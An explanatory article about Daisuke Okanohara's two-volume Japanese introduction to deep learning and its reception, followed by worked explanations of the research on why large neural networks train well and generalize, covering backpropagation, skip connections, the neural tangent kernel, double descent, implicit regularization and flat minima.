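# Daisuke Okanohara's two books on how and why deep learning works

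## What are the two books, and how did Japanese readers receive them?

ディープラーニングを支える技術 ("The technologies that support deep learning") is a two-volume Japanese-language introduction to deep learning by Daisuke Okanohara, a computer scientist and company founder. Gijutsu-Hyoron-sha published both volumes in 2022. The first covers technical foundations, and the second is subtitled "The greatest mystery of neural networks".

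In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from a finite set of observations, so a programmer doesn't have to write the rule. Atsushi Nitanda (2021), in *深層学習の基礎と展望* ("Foundations and prospects of deep learning"), defines deep learning as machine learning with a neural network as the model. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit receives signals in proportion to the weights on its incoming links, applies a fixed transformation called an activation function to them, and sends the result on. Units usually sit in layers, each feeding the next, and "deep" means that there are many layers.

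Okanohara, born in 1982, founded Preferred Infrastructure with friends in 2006, while still a student. He received a doctorate in information science and technology from the University of Tokyo in 2010. In 2014 he co-founded Preferred Networks, which now develops AI chips, computing infrastructure and generative models, along with products built on them. He was its president in September 2026, when the company announced that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries planned to invest 10 billion yen (*三菱重工とPFN、資本業務提携契約を締結*, 2026).

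### The two volumes

The full title of the first volume adds 「正解」を導くメカニズム[技術基礎], roughly "the mechanism that leads to the 'right answer' (technical foundations)". Both volumes came out in 2022, this one first. Kazuki Tanaka, who teaches in the informatics department of Kindai University's engineering faculty, describes the book in the faculty's reading guide, under the title *初学者のためのディープラーニング講座* ("A deep learning course for beginners", 2023). He writes that Okanohara reviews the history of artificial intelligence, then uses many figures to explain machine learning as a whole and deep learning as its most developed form. The book closes with three fields that deep learning transformed: image recognition, speech recognition and natural language processing.

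There is probably a chapter on later improvements to networks, between the basics and the applications. It would cover normalization (rescaling the signals inside a network to keep them in a workable range), skip connections (paths that add a layer's unchanged input to its output) and attention (a way for a network to weight some parts of its input more than others).

The second volume, Okanohara's *ディープラーニングを支える技術 2* (2022), came out in May. It has 271 pages and an index, and cost 2,980 yen. Hitotsubashi University's library catalogues it under the subtitle alone, as *ニューラルネットワーク最大の謎* (2022). The summary in the National Diet Library's record describes it as a guide to the more advanced techniques of deep learning for people new to the subject. The front matter suits the newcomers, with pages on how the book is organized and a section clarifying basic terms. Chapter 0, "What is deep learning?",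 then covers representation learning, task learning and how the explanation will proceed.

Jun Sakuma's 2019 University of Tsukuba lecture, *機械学習(9) ニューラルネットワーク1 基礎とCNN*, gives the background to these two terms. Older machine learning mostly used linear models and depended on good features, meaning the measurements of an image or a sentence that matter for the question at hand. Specialists in vision, speech and language each designed their features by hand. Deep learning is an attempt to learn the features from the data as well. That part of the work is usually called representation learning. Task learning, on the natural reading of Okanohara's heading, is using the features to produce the answer.

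The library's list of contents stops at chapter 0. The later chapters probably cover optimization (why training works), generalization (why a trained network works on new data), generative models, reinforcement learning (in which a program improves by trial and reward), and finally the future of AI.

This outline is based on library records and Tanaka's description, not on the text of either book. Those sources don't confirm the parts marked "probably". The sections below therefore describe the theory in research from the period, which is only a guide to what Okanohara himself argues.

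Okanohara published a third book, *AI技術の最前線* ("The front line of AI technology"), with Nikkei BP in August 2022. It covers 73 advanced techniques and, according to the trade description, makes no allowances for the reader. This suggests that he kept his harder material for a different audience from that of the two volumes.

### Reception

In a recommendation dated 1 October 2023, Tanaka describes the first volume as broad and deep, yet plainly written, and suggests it to anyone who wants an easy way into deep learning from the basics. He considers it and its sequel required reading for beginners in AI.

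The praise for plain writing concerns the first volume, the one under review. The second is mentioned only in the closing line, so Tanaka's entry gives no direct evidence on whether a beginner can get through its 271 pages on advanced techniques without help. He also writes as a teacher choosing books for students, in a publication meant to recommend them. His entry contains no complaints about missing code or skipped proofs, but one would not expect to find them in a guide of that sort.

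Libraries also bought the second volume. The National Diet Library, Hitotsubashi, the prefectural libraries of Fukui, Gifu, Kagawa and Ehime, and Nagoya's city library all have copies. This shows that librarians thought a general reader might want it, and the National Diet Library likewise classes its audience as "general", but it doesn't show what readers thought of it. One lecturer's verdict and a handful of library copies are too little evidence to say what Japanese engineers in general thought of the books.

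### The mystery in the subtitle

Complaints that nobody could explain deep learning were familiar in Japan well before 2022. In the preface to a textbook on the subject, Takayuki Okatani (2015) wrote that everyone could see how well it performed but that theory had not caught up. Researchers could not convincingly explain why many layers should do better than few. They could not tell whether the method would suit a problem until they tried it, or what had gone wrong when it failed. Okatani thought the field had not moved far in this respect since the 1980s. In 2019 Sakuma was likewise telling students that the methods had little theoretical backing and that the question "why is that?" often went unanswered.

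These complaints are about a general lack of theory. The name "greatest mystery" best fits a narrower puzzle, which a small example illustrates.

A spring stretches by exactly 2 cm for every kilogram hung on it. A student who does not know this hangs weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kg and measures stretches of 2.5, 3.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 10 cm. Four of the five readings are off by half a centimetre. Statisticians call such errors noise.

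The student first tries a straight line:

stretch = a + b × weight

The adjustable numbers a and b are the *parameters* of this model. Training means choosing them so that the line passes close to the measurements. The student needs a score for how far off the line is, and a common choice is the average of the five squared gaps between measured and predicted stretch. This is the *training error*, the error on the data used for the fitting.

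A formula gives the best a and b for a line directly, but neural networks have no such formula, so researchers use *gradient descent*. They start with some values for the parameters, work out in which direction a small change would lower the training error fastest, take a small step that way, and repeat. Suppose the student starts with a = 0 and b = 0, so that the line predicts no stretch. The training error is then 43.4. Its slope is −12 with respect to a and −43.6 with respect to b, so raising either parameter lowers the error, and raising b lowers it faster. With a step of one hundredth of the slope, a becomes 0.12 and b becomes 0.436, and the error drops to about 25.4. After many such steps the parameters settle at a = 0.3 and b = 1.9, where the error is 0.18 and no small change improves it. Going through a million examples at every step would be slow, so in practice engineers use a small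 random batch each time, a method called *stochastic* gradient descent.

An error of 0.18 is not zero, and the student may want a better fit. A more flexible curve offers one:

stretch = a + b × weight + c × weight² + d × weight³ + e × weight⁴

This model has five parameters for five measurements, and exactly one setting of them makes the curve pass through every point, so the training error is zero. But the student presumably wants to predict how far the spring will stretch under weights not yet tried, and the curve does worse at that.

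| New weight | True stretch | Line predicts | Curve predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kg | 3.00 cm | 3.15 cm | 2.21 cm |
| 4.5 kg | 9.00 cm | 8.85 cm | 8.05 cm |
| 6 kg | 12.00 cm | 11.70 cm | 25.00 cm |

At 6 kg the curve is wrong by more than the whole true stretch. It does badly between the measured points too: it passes through 2.5 cm at 1 kg and is down to 2.21 cm at 1.5 kg, as if a heavier weight made the spring shorter. The average squared error on data kept out of the fitting is the *test error*. Over these three weights it is about 0.05 for the line and about 57 for the curve. Nearly all of the 57 comes from the 6 kg prediction, but if one drops that weight the curve's test error is still more than thirty times the line's. (The line's test error is lower than its training error only because the true values in the table contain no misreadings.)

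The curve has *overfitted*. It goes through every point, so it reproduces the half-centimetre misreadings as exactly as the spring's behaviour, and this makes it swing about between and beyond the points. The line can't bend, so it can't fit most of the noise. *Generalization* is the opposite of overfitting, where the test error stays low as well as the training error.

One more parameter makes matters worse in a different way. Add to the curve the term

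f × (weight − 1)(weight − 2)(weight − 3)(weight − 4)(weight − 5)

At each of the five measured weights, one of the brackets is zero, so the term vanishes and the fit stays perfect whatever f is. At 6 kg, the product of the brackets is 120, so the prediction shifts by 120 × f. One value of f gives the correct 12 cm, but others give 1,000 cm or a negative stretch. All these curves have a training error of zero, so we can't choose between them from the measurements alone. A model like this, with more parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly, is *overparameterized*.

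Large neural networks are usually in this position, by a wide margin. In *An Invitation to Machine Learning*, Yoshihisa Shinozawa (2021) contrasts them with the famous models of natural phenomena, such as the law of the spring, which have only a few parameters. In Sakuma's lecture, a typical deep learning problem has a million training examples, say a thousand images for each of a thousand categories. According to Okatani (2021), in *深層学習の現在* ("Deep learning today"), the number of parameters ranges from millions to hundreds of millions or more, and training sets them to reproduce the examples faithfully. By the reasoning that applies to the spring, a network at the upper end of that range should fail on any image it has not seen.

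Okatani lists object recognition, machine translation and speech recognition among the hard problems that only deep learning had solved, with accuracy comparable to a person's. His abstract does mention a related weakness, shortcut learning, in which a network relies too heavily on peculiarities of its training data. A hypothetical network might tell cows from camels by the grass or sand in the background, and then fail on a cow at the beach. This limits how far networks generalize, but the five-parameter curve would lead one to expect a much worse failure, with poor predictions even on ordinary new photographs of cows in fields.

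Training needs explaining as well as prediction, and the spring example makes training look easier than it is. Both of the student's models only multiply the parameters by fixed quantities and add up the results. The training error, plotted against the parameters, is therefore shaped like a bowl, and gradient descent with small enough steps will reach the bottom from any starting point. In a network with several layers, the weights in later layers act on signals that earlier weights have already changed, with an activation function in between. The error surface is no longer a bowl, and there is no obvious reason why gradient descent from a random starting point should find a good solution.

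## Why can such large networks be trained at all?

With the hand-made features and simple models of older machine learning, the training error usually had the bowl shape of the spring example, so training was easy. Seiya Tokui (2015) of Preferred Networks explains in *最適化から見たディープラーニングの考え方* ("The thinking behind deep learning, seen from optimization") how deep learning made training hard. He splits the avoidable error on new data into three parts. *Approximation error* remains even with the best possible parameters, *estimation error* comes from having only finite data, and *optimization error* arises when training stops short of the best fit. Better hand-made features lowered the approximation error while training stayed easy. Deep learning starts with a model so flexible that the approximation error is already small, and the remaining difficulty is reducing the estimation and optimization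 errors. Okanohara commented on a draft of Tokui's article, so he knew this division, whether or not his second volume uses it.

### From data to representations

In symbols, a layer computes

new signals = f(W × old signals + b)

Here W is the table of weights, b is a list of constants, one for each unit, and f is the activation function. Tokui calls the units in the middle layers "nameless variables". Nobody gives them a meaning beforehand, and training determines what each one responds to.

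Suppose a lamp should light when exactly one of two switches is on. No rule of the form a + b × first + c × second gives the right answer in all four cases. Any such rule's predictions for "both off" and "both on" have the same sum as its predictions for the two mixed cases, but the right answers add up to 0 and 2. A network can add two hidden units between the switches and the lamp, with the activation function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Unit 1 computes max(0, first + second), and unit 2 computes max(0, first + second − 1).

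| Switches | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − 2 × unit 2 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both on | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden layer has converted the switch settings into a new form, called a representation, on which a simple weighted sum works. In an image network, the early layers typically respond to edges and the later ones to textures, parts and objects, each layer building on the previous one.

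Representations learned for one task can also be useful for another. Engineers often train a network on a large collection of images, keep its earlier layers, attach new final layers and train those on a much smaller collection. Tokui writes that this helps when the two tasks require similar features.

### How each parameter gets its share of the error

In the lamp example, a person picked the weights, but training has to find them. This requires the slope of the error with respect to every parameter, including those many layers away from the output. *Backpropagation* computes these slopes using the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies the slopes of successive operations.

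Take a network with one hidden unit. The input is 2 and the correct output is 5.

hidden = max(0, w₁ × 2), prediction = w₂ × hidden, error = (prediction − 5)²

With w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, the hidden signal is 1, the prediction is 3 and the error is 4. The calculation then runs backwards:

1. The slope of the error with respect to the prediction is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4.
2. The prediction is w₂ times the hidden signal, so the slope for w₂ is −4 × 1 = −4.
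3. By the same product, the slope for the hidden signal is −4 × 3 = −12.
4. The activation function has slope 1 here and the input is 2, so the slope for w₁ is −12 × 1 × 2 = −24.

A gradient step changes each weight by one hundredth of its slope, raising w₁ to 0.74 and w₂ to 3.04. The prediction becomes about 4.5, and the error drops from 4 to about 0.25.

In a full-sized layer each unit feeds many others, so its slope is the sum of the contributions along every route from it to the output. For a network with a million parameters, backpropagation computes all million slopes in one forward and one backward pass, while measuring them by nudging one parameter at a time would take a million runs.

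### Fifty layers deep

The multiplication causes trouble when there are many layers. If each of fifty layers multiplies the backward signal by 0.8, what reaches the first layer is

0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000014

of the original, and the early layers hardly change. This is the *vanishing gradient* problem. The S-shaped activation functions that were once standard made it worse, because they flatten out for large inputs. The common sigmoid has a slope of at most 0.25 anywhere. The function max(0, x), known as ReLU, has slope 1 for every positive input, and Tokui gives this as the reason for its popularity. The weights still multiply the signal, though, so ReLU alone doesn't guarantee a healthy product.

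A skip connection changes the factor itself. Because it adds the layer's input to its output, the slope becomes 1 plus the layer's own slope. If that slope is 0.01, fifty layers give

1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64

and the signal arrives intact. If the layer's own slope were 0.8, however, the product would be 1.8⁵⁰, nearly six trillion, so the added part has to stay small.

Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft introduced skip connections of this kind in 2015, after finding that an ordinary 56-layer network had a higher training error than a 20-layer one. The deeper network could in principle have copied the shallower one and used its extra layers to pass signals along unchanged, but training did not find that solution. He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients were the cause, since the network's gradients looked healthy. They suggested that a layer with a skip connection is easier to train because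 it only needs to learn a correction to its input.

*Normalization* kept their gradients healthy. It subtracts the average from a group of signals and divides by their spread. Signals of 100, 102 and 104 become roughly −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and two trainable parameters can then rescale and shift them. The next layer gets inputs in a steady range even while the earlier layers are changing. Normalization's inventors credited its success to this steadiness, but Shibani Santurkar and colleagues disputed that in 2018. They added random shifts after the normalization and the networks still trained well, so they argued that the real benefit is a smoother error surface.

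*Attention* shortens routes as well. In older networks for text, a signal from the first word of a sentence took one step per word to reach the last, and was multiplied at each step. Attention connects any two words directly. It scores how relevant each word is to the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average. Because the weights depend on the input, the network can select different words in different sentences. Taiji Suzuki (2023), a learning theorist at the University of Tokyo, argues in the slides *深層学習理論のフロンティア* ("Frontiers of deep learning theory") that this selection lets such networks handle very long inputs.

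The depth that causes these difficulties may not be needed to represent the answer. Tokui cites experiments in which a shallow network was trained to copy the output probabilities of a trained deep network and reached the same accuracy. Shallow networks trained only on the labels did worse. The probabilities carry more information than the labels. For a photograph of a fox, for example, "dog" gets a higher score than "car", though both are wrong. Tokui concludes that shallow networks have enough expressive power, and that depth probably matters for estimation or optimization.

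### Why gradient descent doesn't get stuck

These techniques keep the slopes usable, but they don't explain why following the slopes downhill should lead to a good solution. Okanohara's August 2022 book for more advanced readers, *AI技術の最前線*, opens with an item called "Why can deep learning learn well?", in a chapter on efforts to work out the underlying principles.

Even with only two parameters, the error surface may not be shaped like a bowl. Let the prediction be w₁ × w₂ and the target 1, so that the error is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both perfect, but halfway between them, at (0, 0), the error is 1. In a bowl, the midpoint of two lowest points would be just as low. The slope at (0, 0) is also zero, so gradient descent started there would not move. Large networks usually reach almost zero training error, even though one would expect them to have countless flat places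 like this, some at the bottom of valleys where the error is still high and gradient descent would get stuck.

The flat point at (0, 0) is a *saddle*, where the error falls if both parameters move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. At a real trap, the error rises in every direction. Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014 that such points are rare when there are many parameters. If each direction independently had an equal chance of curving up or down, a flat point with 20 parameters would be a trap about once in a million cases. The directions aren't independent, but Tokui gives a more careful argument, using random matrices, that the chance still falls exponentially as parameters are added. For one class of random surfaces, physicists had also shown that flat points with high error are mostly saddles, while the minima all have similarly low error, so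 any of them would be nearly as good as the best one.

A network's error surface is not random, but Dauphin and colleagues found a similar pattern in small trained networks. Even harmless saddles slow training, because the surface around them is nearly flat, and Tokui considers them a major obstacle for networks with up to 100 million parameters. One remedy, RMSprop, divides each slope by its recent typical size, so the steps don't shrink just because the surface has flattened.

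Results about width do not need the assumption of randomness. Suzuki presents a theorem by Luca Venturi and colleagues for networks with one hidden layer. If that layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, then from any setting of the parameters there is a path to a best possible setting along which the error never exceeds its starting value. More units provide more ways to lower the error, so no valley is closed off. The condition is demanding, since a million training images would require a million hidden units. Suzuki also points out that the theorem does not establish whether gradient descent can find the path.

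### The wide-network proof and its price

Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler answered that question for extremely wide networks in 2018. Suppose a network has 10,000 hidden units and scales down each one's contribution to the output by the square root of that number, to 0.01. Moving one weight by 0.01 then shifts the output by about 0.0001. If all 10,000 weights move by that much in helpful directions, the output shifts by 1. With a million units, moves of 0.001 are enough. The wider the network, the less each weight has to move, and over a very short distance any smooth curve is practically straight:

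output ≈ starting output + sum of (slope for each parameter × its change)

This is a linear model, like the student's line for the spring, in which fixed slopes multiply adjustable numbers. With squared error, the loss is again bowl-shaped, and gradient descent provably reaches the bottom.

The *neural tangent kernel* governs how this training proceeds. For a pair of inputs, it is the sum over all parameters of the product of the two slopes, and it measures how far a training step on one input shifts the prediction for the other. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays fixed throughout training, and different patterns of error shrink at different fixed rates. If one pattern halves at each step and another loses half a percent, about a thousandth of the first and 95% of the second remain after ten steps. According to Suzuki, smooth patterns shrink faster than finely detailed ones.

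Okanohara followed this work. In a post reproduced on the wiki page *Suzuki, Daiji* (a misreading of Suzuki's first name), he praised another set of Suzuki's slides for covering the neural tangent kernel among other topics. He doubted that anything so comprehensive existed in English. He didn't say in the post how far he thought the theory explains real networks.

The main objection to the proof is serious. If no weight moves appreciably, the hidden units keep computing the same features as they did with their random starting weights. Training only finds a good way to combine those fixed features, as in the older methods, except that here the features are random. The second volume gives representation learning a heading in its introductory chapter, and Tokui calls layered representations the essential point of deep learning. By that standard, the proof covers a network without its most important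 ability, which is learning its own features.

Fixed features can make a method much less accurate. One of Suzuki's examples is learning a function that is flat except for three sudden jumps. With n training examples, the error of deep learning shrinks like 1/n, while the error of kernel methods, which use fixed features, shrinks only like 1/√n. For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, that is 0.0001 against 0.01. The average of two three-jump functions can have six jumps, and a fixed-feature method has to handle all such mixtures, while a network can place its features at the three jumps. But the comparison uses the best-fitting deep network, and in discussing a closely related result Suzuki says that he simply assumes optimization succeeds. So there are proofs that training works without learned features, and separate proofs that learned features are valuable, but the latter don't show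 that training finds them.

By 2022 researchers were starting to close this gap. Jimmy Ba, Suzuki and colleagues analysed taking a single gradient step on the hidden layer of a very wide network, then fitting the output weights as usual. After a tiny step, the network predicted no better than with its random features. A medium step helped, but the hidden layer learned only the linear part of the true function. A step that grew with the square root of the width beat the fixed random features, because it pushed the units towards a shared direction related to the true function. One update can therefore produce useful features, provided the step is too large for the tangent-kernel approximation to hold.

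Another approach, *mean-field* analysis, divides each unit's contribution by the width instead of its square root. The weights then have to move substantially, so features do change. The analysis tracks the distribution of the units and ignores which unit is which. In the two-parameter example, averaging the perfect settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) gave a bad one, but a network that averages the outputs of one unit of each kind still gives the correct answer of 1. As a function of the distribution, the error is bowl-shaped again. In 2022 Atsushi Nitanda, Denny Wu and Suzuki, and separately Lénaïc Chizat, used this to prove fast convergence. Their proofs assume one hidden layer with infinitely many units and a little random noise added during training, so they too don't closely match everyday practice.

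The choice of scaling is still useful in practice. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to scale the starting weights and step sizes so that features keep developing as a network widens. This lets engineers tune the settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. Suzuki mentions the method's use in training GPT models and puts the saving at several hundred million yen.

### Lucky subnetworks and unstable steps

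In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained a network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the rest to their exact starting values, and trained again. On small image tasks, subnetworks with a fifth of the original weights or fewer matched the full network's accuracy. The same subnetworks did worse when given new random starting values. Frankle and Carbin called the successful subnetworks "winning tickets" and conjectured that a large network trains well because it contains so many subnetworks that one is likely to be a winning ticket. The experiments show that such subnetworks exist, but not that large networks succeed because of them, and finding one required training the whole network first. In later work on larger networks, the method worked reliably only when the weights were reset to their values from shortly after training began, so lucky starting values can't be the whole explanation.

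All these accounts leave out an instability that occurs in ordinary training. On a simple bowl with curvature s, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 19, the factor is −0.9, so the parameter switches sides at each step but gets closer to the bottom. With a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, and after fifty steps the parameter is more than a hundred times as far away as it was at the start. Classical theory therefore requires the curvature to stay below 2/η, here 20. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that networks trained on all their data at once routinely fail to meet this condition. The curvature climbs to about 2/η and stays near it, while the error rises and falls from step to step but decreases in the long run.

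Cohen and colleagues explained how this works in a paper on "central flows", presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. When the parameters start to bounce across a steep valley, the bouncing itself pushes them, on average, towards places where the valley is wider. The curvature drops, the bouncing dies down, and the cycle begins again. The central flow is an equation for the smooth path through the middle of the bounces, and it closely matched the measured course of training in several kinds of network. The same analysis covers RMSprop, which moves towards regions where it can take larger steps. The derivation is informal, doesn't yet include the randomness of small batches, and doesn't prove that the path ends at zero error. The analysis still counts against the tangent-kernel picture as a description of real networks, since in that picture the curvature would hardly change during training.

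## Why do networks with so many parameters predict well on new data?

Even a proof that training always reaches zero error would not explain good predictions, as the five-parameter spring curve shows. Classical statistics has a rule of thumb for how badly such a model should do. Masaaki Imaizumi (2021), a theorist at the University of Tokyo, compared it with practice in *AIの原理を解き明かす新理論* ("A new theory to uncover the principles of AI"), a talk for the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST):

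error ∝ number of parameters ÷ number of training examples

In a linear model, each added parameter gives the fit one more way to follow the noise. With p parameters and n measurements, the fitted curve picks up about p/n of the noise, measured by its average square. For 1,000 measurements, that share is about 1% with 10 parameters and 50% with 500.

Imaizumi's counterexamples were VGG19, an image network with about 100 million parameters, and GPT-3, a language model with about 100 billion. VGG19 learned from ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million photographs, so it had about 78 parameters per photograph. Under the rule it should have been useless, but adding parameters had kept improving the predictions. GPT-3 is a less clear case because it learned from about 300 billion word fragments, but about a third of a parameter per fragment is still high by the rule's standard.

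The parameter count is only a rough stand-in for *capacity*, the quantity the theory uses, which measures how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, mention the curves sin(αx), which have only one parameter but infinite capacity. The central theorem of the classical theory is that if a class has finite capacity, then with enough data the training error of every model in it is close to its test error. The lower the capacity, the less data this takes. An obvious way to save the theory was therefore to suppose that large networks have low capacity in practice, despite all their parameters.

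### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the correct labels in standard image datasets with random ones, then trained the usual networks with the usual settings. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so a network of low capacity would have kept a high training error.

| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
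|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The test accuracies on random labels are what guessing would give, since CIFAR-10 has ten categories and ImageNet has a thousand. The networks had memorized the training labels, including those of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and this took only a little longer than learning the true labels. They could even fit images made of random pixels.

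Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each. Their construction projects the examples onto a line so that each lands at a different point. Each example then gets a hidden unit max(0, position − threshold), with the threshold just before that example's point. The first example activates only the first unit, whose output weight is set to give the right label. The second example activates the first two units, and the second unit's output weight corrects the first unit's error. The same correction is repeated for each later example. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, this comes to 102,352 weights, far fewer than the small Inception network's 1.65 million or so.

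The usual precautions against overfitting can't explain the good results on true labels, because the networks in the table used none. When Zhang and colleagues added randomly cropped copies of the images and a penalty on large weights, small Inception's accuracy rose from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, the full set of precautions raised accuracy from 59.80% to 77.84%. Even without them, the network classified about 60% of images correctly among a thousand categories, so it was already generalizing.

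The architecture, number of parameters and training method were the same for both sets of labels, so they cannot explain the difference in test accuracy by themselves. An explanation has to involve the data too. In a further experiment, only some of the labels were random. The networks still fitted all the labels, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random ones, so the networks were learning the remaining real pattern while memorizing the rest.

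### The second descent

In the textbook account, test error plotted against model size forms a U, because small models miss real patterns and large ones fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve past the interpolation threshold, the point where the model can fit every training example. Test error peaked there and then fell again, often below the bottom of the U. They named this *double descent*.

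Belkin and colleagues' clearest case was a network with one hidden layer of random, fixed units, where training sets only the output weights. They trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits and varied the number of units. Error on new data peaked at 10,000 units, one per example, where the network was no better than guessing. They then trained both layers of an ordinary network on 4,000 digits. With ten outputs per digit, it had 40,000 numbers to match, and the threshold was at about 40,000 parameters, or only around 50 hidden units. They found a similar curve for random forests, which average many decision trees, when they first enlarged the trees and then added more.

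In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the same shape in modern networks. They varied the width of ResNets and plain convolutional networks for images, and of transformers for translation. The peak again fell where the network could only just fit its training data. Anything that made the data harder to fit, such as wrong labels or more examples, moved the peak towards larger networks. Some transformers even translated worse after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000, because the extra data had moved the peak to their size. Longer training could also take a large network of fixed size over the peak, so that its test error fell, rose and fell again.

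The student's five-parameter curve was at the threshold, where the only perfect fit has to bend to match every misreading. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that the same thing happens to networks at the peak, but that larger networks have many perfect fits, and training finds one that fits the noise with little harm to its predictions. *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (Windows on Theory, 2019) illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 1,000. Fitted by gradient descent, it passes through every training point and still follows the true curve closely.

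The peak is easy to overemphasize, because it doesn't always appear. With correct labels, the ResNets had a peak on CIFAR-100 but only a plateau on CIFAR-10. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, possibly because common practices such as stopping training early remove it. Belkin and colleagues thought that many ImageNet networks were on the classical side of the threshold, because reaching it with a million images and a thousand outputs each would take about a billion parameters, ten times as many as VGG19 has. That estimate looks too high, since Inception V3 fitted 95% of the random ImageNet labels with only about 24 million parameters.

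### Which perfect fit does training choose?

Models that fit the data perfectly can still make very different predictions, as happened when the spring curve was given a sixth parameter. The second descent therefore depends on which of these models training produces.

Take a model with two parameters and one training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5:

prediction = w₁ × 1 + w₂ × 2

Every pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits exactly, including (1, 2), (5, 0) and (3, 1). Gradient descent starts at (0, 0), where the prediction is 5 too low. The slopes of the squared error are −10 for w₁ and −20 for w₂. With a step of one hundredth of the slope, the parameters move to (0.1, 0.2). Because the second input is twice the first, the slope for w₂ is always twice the slope for w₁, so the parameters stay on the line (t, 2t). The gap between the prediction and 5 shrinks by a tenth at each step, and the parameters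 converge to (1, 2), where t + 4t = 5.

No perfect fit is smaller. Any other has the form (1 + 2s, 2 − s), and its squared size is

(1 + 2s)² + (2 − s)² = 5 + 5s²

which is lowest at s = 0. Nobody told the program to prefer small parameters. The preference comes from starting at zero and following the slopes, and theorists call such an effect *implicit regularization*. Starting from (5, 0), gradient descent would simply have stayed there.

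Fits that match the training data equally well can give different predictions on new inputs. At (2, 1), the fit (1, 2) predicts 4 and the fit (5, 0) predicts 10. Gradient descent finds (1, 2), so its prediction is correct if those are the true parameters but off by 6 if the true parameters are (5, 0). The training error is zero in both cases. Gradient descent's preference for one fit over another therefore improves predictions only when it suits the data.

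It also depends on the units, because changing them changes which fit is smallest. If someone records the second quantity in units ten times as large, the training input becomes (1, 0.2) and the new one (2, 0.1). Gradient descent from zero then reaches about (4.81, 0.96) and predicts 9.7 instead of 4, although the facts are the same.

Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to a preference for small fits. A larger model contains more perfect fits to the training data, so its smallest perfect fit is smaller, and often smoother, than a smaller model's. In one example with ten data points, the size of the fit fell from about 695 with 40 random units to 159 with 4,000. They could identify exactly which fit their random-unit models used. For networks in which all layers are trained, the preference is a conjecture, except in special cases such as extremely wide networks that behave like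 linear models.

Zhang and colleagues had already found a case where larger weights came with better predictions. A linear method that picks the smallest weights that fit the training data perfectly got 1.2% of handwritten digits wrong. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform halved the error to 0.6%, although the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390.

If the preference has to suit the data, one needs to know which data suit neural networks. Imaizumi's group has studied this. One of its theorems is about functions that are smooth except for sudden changes at certain boundaries, and it proves an advantage for deep learning over older methods, much as in Suzuki's three-jump example. Another is about data with a hidden low dimension. A digit image may have 784 pixels, but if digits really vary in only about ten ways (slant, thickness and so on), the images fill only a thin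 ten-dimensional sheet. The error of deep learning then shrinks roughly like

n^(−2β/(2β + d))

where β is the smoothness of the true function and d is the hidden dimension instead of the number of pixels. With β = 2 and 10,000 examples, leaving out constants and logarithms, that gives about 0.07 for d = 10 and 0.95 for d = 784. Random labels have no such smooth function behind them.

### Flat valleys

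Another idea is that training tends to find *flat* minima, where the error stays low over a wide region around the solution. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued for this idea in 1997. If the error barely changes when a weight moves from 0.73 to 0.7, one decimal place is enough to describe that weight. A flat solution therefore has a short description, which leaves less room for memorized noise. In 2017, Nitish Keskar and colleagues found that training with small random batches tended to end in flatter minima than training with large ones, and that the small-batch networks generalized better.

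Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, found a basic problem with the idea. Take a network with one hidden unit:

prediction = w₂ × max(0, w₁ × input)

Multiplying w₁ by 10 makes the hidden signal ten times as large, and dividing w₂ by 10 cancels this, so the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same prediction for every input. If the input and target are both 1, raising w₂ by 0.1 at (1, 1) changes the prediction to 1.1, with a squared error of 0.01. The same change at (10, 0.1) gives a prediction of 2 and a squared error of 1. The second setting is a hundred times as sharp in that direction, yet both have the same test error because they are the same function. Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-error region doesn't help either, because Dinh and colleagues proved that in such networks this volume is infinite around every minimum, so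 all minima would count as equally flat.

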